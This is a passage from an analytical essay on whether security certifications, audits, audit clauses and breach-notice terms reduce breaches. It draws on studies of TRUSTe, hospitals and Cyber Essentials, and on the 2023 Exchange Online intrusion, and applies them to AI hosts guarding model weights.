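A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which those with the most to hide are the keenest to obtain a sign of quality. A site that spreads spyware gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust. If the certifier mostly takes applicants' word for their conduct, the spyware site gets the seal too. A certificate is evidence that its holder is trustworthy only if trustworthy organisations are more likely to obtain it than untrustworthy ones.

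TRUSTe relied heavily on self-assessment and users' complaints. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require a change at the site concerned. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members look better in the table. But at the uncertified rate, about seven of 287 sites would be untrustworthy, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, he estimated that BBBOnLine members were less trustworthy than uncertified sites, though this result was not statistically significant either. His study is therefore good evidence against lax certification but only weak evidence that strict certification works.

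TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or pages. This reply has merit, because a certifier could improve every site it accepts and still have below-average members if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. Edelman compared certified sites with others but did not measure how the certified sites would have behaved without the seal.

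The study also concerns junk mail and spyware rather than stolen data, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. It doesn't show that SOC 2 reports go mainly to bad hosts. An accountant who signs one has to test controls, and large customers are warier than ordinary web users. But an unknown AI host still has a strong incentive to seek a report, since its first clean one helps it far more than another helps Amazon. A developer should be especially careful with an unknown host that offers only the easiest assurance to get.

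### How selection can imitate protection

More often, one would expect the better-run organisations to seek certification. The certificate then looks effective even if it does nothing. Suppose that well-resourced organisations suffer a breach at a rate of 1% a year and all others at 4%, whether or not they are certified. Suppose also that 80% of certified organisations are well resourced, compared with 20% of uncertified ones. In a year, 1,000 organisations of each kind would have the following breaches:

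| | 1,000 certified organisations | 1,000 uncertified organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches at well-resourced organisations | 800 × 1% = 8 | 200 × 1% = 2 |
| Breaches at other organisations | 200 × 4% = 8 | 800 × 4% = 32 |
| Total | 16 | 34 |
| Overall breach rate | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Certified organisations have 53% fewer breaches than uncertified ones, but no single organisation's risk would change if it gave up its certificate.

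Selection of this kind could not produce a gap larger than 75% in the example, even if every certified organisation were well resourced and every uncertified one were not. For selection alone to explain the 80% reduction in claims under Cyber Essentials, some organisations would have to be at least five times as likely to claim as others. To explain the 92% figure, they would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely. Differences that large are possible between a firm with its own security team and one with no trained IT staff. Still, the size of the gap is a reason to think that the scheme, or at least the five controls, does some good against common attacks.

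Researchers can reduce selection bias by matching certified organisations with uncertified ones of similar size, wealth and past breaches, but they cannot match on traits they can't observe, such as how much the chief executive cares about security. A rule that requires certification would provide a better test, because it would also certify organisations that would not have chosen it. Britain has such a rule for some government contracts, and 35% of the certificate holders that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed named it as their main reason for first getting certified. Comparing these suppliers' insurance claims before and after the rule took effect, and with those of similar firms it does not cover, would be more informative than the headline figures.

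### What hospitals show about cause

The best causal research comes from American hospitals, which have to report many breaches publicly. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examines a federal programme that paid hospitals for using electronic health records properly, which included protecting the data. To be paid, a hospital had to "attest" that it met the requirements. This attestation was the hospital's own declaration rather than an accountant's opinion, although the government could audit the hospital later.

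Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. Hospitals that had attested suffered fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

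The finding on insiders is the most worrying for frontier developers, because a bribed technician is among the attackers they most need to stop. But malicious insiders are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The hospitals also attested to a broad set of requirements for health records, and a proper audit of who can enter a data hall might work better.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, suggests that compliance helps some organisations more than others. Compliance significantly improved actual security at hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect at those with mature ones. If AI hosting works the same way, an audit would do more good at a start-up like Volta than at Google, which already has a large security staff. However, the hospitals reported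 their own compliance, and unlike some AI hosts, they were not building a new site every few months.

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, so the study concerns equipment rather than certificates. Contrary to their expectations, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in the first year.

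Security technology is unlikely to cause breaches. Hospitals with more of it may be larger targets, or may notice more of their breaches, since one of the ten technologies is designed to detect them. Organisations also tend to buy security after a breach, but Angst and colleagues compared technology and breaches in different years and found that the order made little difference.

Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt security "symbolically". A hospital might, for example, install an intrusion detector to satisfy regulators without assigning anyone to read its alerts. In hospitals that the researchers classed as symbolic adopters, more technology was associated with a rising risk of breaches over time. In the others, which they called substantive adopters, the risk did not rise significantly. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, and teaching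 hospitals were less likely.

Symbolic adoption fits hosting well. A host could install badge readers on every door because the auditor will ask about them, and never look at the alarms they raise. But the study supports the idea less strongly than it claims to, because it had no data on whether anyone at the hospitals read the alerts. It inferred the two classes, symbolic and substantive adopters, from the hospitals' breach records, so it isn't surprising that one class had more breaches. Its model implied that a symbolic adopter was 38 percentage points more likely than a substantive one to suffer a breach in 2013. Only about 2% of hospitals had a breach that year, so either the symbolic class was very small or the model overestimated the difference.

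The count of breaches also depended on a judgement. When a hospital group reported a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the group, reasoning that most groups share patient records. They found 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson had found 234 using the same databases. Researchers studying AI hosts would likewise have to choose between counting one breach and counting 20 if an intruder entered a network that serves 20 data centres.

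### Skilled attackers and the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

None of these results covers attackers who can spend a million dollars or more on one target, as RAND assumes from SL3 upwards. Cyber Essentials expressly does not address advanced, targeted attacks. An opportunist who finds a hospital's software up to date will probably move on to another hospital, but someone who wants one particular model will keep looking for another way in. A control that prevents 99% of ordinary attacks may therefore only delay a targeted one.

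Even deep technical evaluations can miss critical vulnerabilities. Governments and laboratories evaluate security products such as smart cards and encryption modules under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140 schemes, often in far more technical depth than a SOC 2 audit. *sec-certs* (2023) notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. These cases don't show how often certified products fail, or whether uncertified ones are worse.

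The best-documented failure at a large cloud is the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's Exchange Online. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, reported on it in April 2024. Hackers whom the board linked to China read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

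The hackers had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made Exchange Online also accept tokens signed with it for business and government accounts. This let the hackers forge tokens for almost any mailbox. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a replacement caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. At the time of the report, Microsoft did not know how the hackers had got the key.

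The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other large clouds had controls Microsoft lacked.

Microsoft's Office 365 services, including Exchange Online, had SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and versions for government customers had FedRAMP authorizations. The detailed audit reports are confidential, so public records don't establish what the auditors tested. The auditors may have treated the consumer login system as outside the boundary of Exchange Online, Microsoft may never have written a control that required it to replace those keys, or the auditors may have missed that such a control had lapsed. A developer would need to ask for a wider scope in the first case, a stricter control in the second, and a better auditor in the third.

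This one intrusion is strong evidence that a host can hold all the usual attestations and still have a basic weakness that a state will exploit. It cannot show that attestations are useless, because nobody knows how many attacks the audited controls stopped. A similar weakness in a managed service could expose model weights if the host's software accepted a forged credential from someone posing as the developer's administrator.

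The board also produced evidence that audits rarely do, because it started from a known failure and worked backwards to the missing controls. It could recommend changes for every cloud, such as disclosing flaws that customers do not have to fix themselves and holding special FedRAMP reviews after serious incidents. The government dissolved the board in early 2025. Its recommendation on disclosure has had only limited effect, according to the Atlantic Council, and this makes research harder. If a cloud provider does not enter a flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, the government cannot add it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. A researcher who used this catalogue to compare clouds might therefore favour those that disclosed least.

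### Too few hosts to count thefts

If thorough audits halved the rate at which thieves steal weights from hosts, from 2% a year to 1%, that would be an excellent result. But a researcher who observed 20 hosts without such audits and 20 with them for five years would expect only two thefts in the first group and one in the second.

Chance could easily hide or reverse such a small difference. At these rates, the audited hosts would have a 39% chance of suffering at least as many thefts as the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researcher would need about 2,300 host-years in each group. With 30 hosts split evenly between the groups, collecting that much data would take about 150 years.

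A record without thefts would not show whether assurance reduces breaches either. If a group of hosts had no thefts in 100 host-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% a year, by the same calculation that bounds the failure rate in an auditor's sample. A large cloud that has run AI models for five years without a known theft contributes five host-years.

The calculation also assumes that researchers learn of every theft. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) matched public reports of breaches with 3,398 companies on the two main American stock exchanges and found 213 breaches at 184 of them between 2005 and 2016. That is roughly one breach a year for every 190 companies. It also cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is between three and 30 times as high, which would mean that 1.6% to 16% of companies are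 breached each year.

Underreporting matters more when some companies underreport more than others. A well-audited host probably keeps better logs, notices more intrusions and has a contract that requires it to report them. If two groups of hosts both suffered breaches at 4% a year, and one reported half of them while the other reported a tenth, the recorded rates would be 2% and 0.4%, and the group that reported more would look five times as dangerous.

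### Whether audit rights and notice clauses change outcomes

An audit clause could reduce breaches even if certificates do not, because the developer chooses what to examine and its own model weights are at risk. No good study seems to have tested this. Researchers would need to know which contracts contain audit clauses, how often customers use them and what happened afterwards. Companies publish almost none of this.

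Surveys of customers who impose security requirements on their suppliers are the closest substitute. In the anniversary speech for Cyber Essentials, the minister said "we know" that organisations that require the certificate from third parties experience fewer third-party incidents. The evaluation that the government published the same day gives this claim little support. Pye Tait Consulting asked 315 certificate holders whether they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers. Only 8% said yes, 35% said no, and 57% found it too difficult to say. Among organisations with 250 or more staff, 5% said yes. The minister may have had other data, and respondents may not have heard about every incident.

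The measurable benefit was time saved for customers. Organisations that checked their suppliers' security spent an average of about four and a half hours on each supplier without a Cyber Essentials certificate. They estimated that they saved 58 minutes if the supplier had the basic certificate and 84 minutes if it had Cyber Essentials Plus. This saving is useful to a small business with many suppliers, but a developer about to give a host its model weights may be worse off if it asks fewer questions because the host has a certificate.

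Some evidence suggests that audits improve security when they find specific problems. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) cites research in which firms improved their security after learning of their own vulnerabilities. The Gujarat trial also found that more honest audits led factories to pollute less, although a regulator could act on those audits. US agencies kept using Microsoft's GCC High even though government reviewers could not get the information they needed about it. An audit right is therefore most likely to help when it reveals a problem that the host did not know about and has a strong reason to fix.

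Notice clauses have a more direct purpose, which is to let the developer limit the damage. In the Exchange Online case, however, the State Department was the customer, and it alerted Microsoft. The department had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, using detailed logs that Microsoft then supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. The alert went off in June 2023, about a month after the hackers got in. A clause requiring Microsoft to report an intrusion within an hour of becoming aware of it would not have helped, because Microsoft learned of this one from its customer. The episode suggests that a developer should bargain for the host's logs at least as hard as for a short notice deadline. Microsoft later gave more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

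Laws that require companies to disclose breaches publicly offer some indirect evidence. Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) point out that these laws vary between American states and over time, which lets researchers compare firms that face different rules. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used this variation in 2011 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. Part of that effect may come from victims who cancel their cards in time, much as a developer could change its keys.

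Public disclosure is also supposed to make companies more careful, mainly because they fear losing customers and revenue. A private notice to one developer creates much less of this pressure, because the host's other customers may never hear of the incident. A notice clause without a right to withdraw the weights or stop paying therefore probably won't make a host much more careful, although it could still help the developer respond.

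Researchers could get better evidence without thousands of host-years of data by counting successful test attacks instead of thefts. Several developers and hosts could agree to audit a randomly chosen half of their data halls and give the rest only the usual reports. A year later, a hired team that did not know which halls had been audited would try to plant a harmless device or reach a dummy weights file in each one. If the team succeeded in 60% of the unaudited halls and 30% of the audited ones, about 40 halls in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

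The trial would need more halls than this if one host ran many of them, because those halls would share staff and procedures. The test team would be weaker than an intelligence agency, and the host would have to fix any weaknesses the team found in the unaudited halls as soon as the trial ended. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the quality of AI audits. This trial would be a good use of that money because it would test whether audits make a data hall harder to break into, rather than whether auditors followed their procedures.
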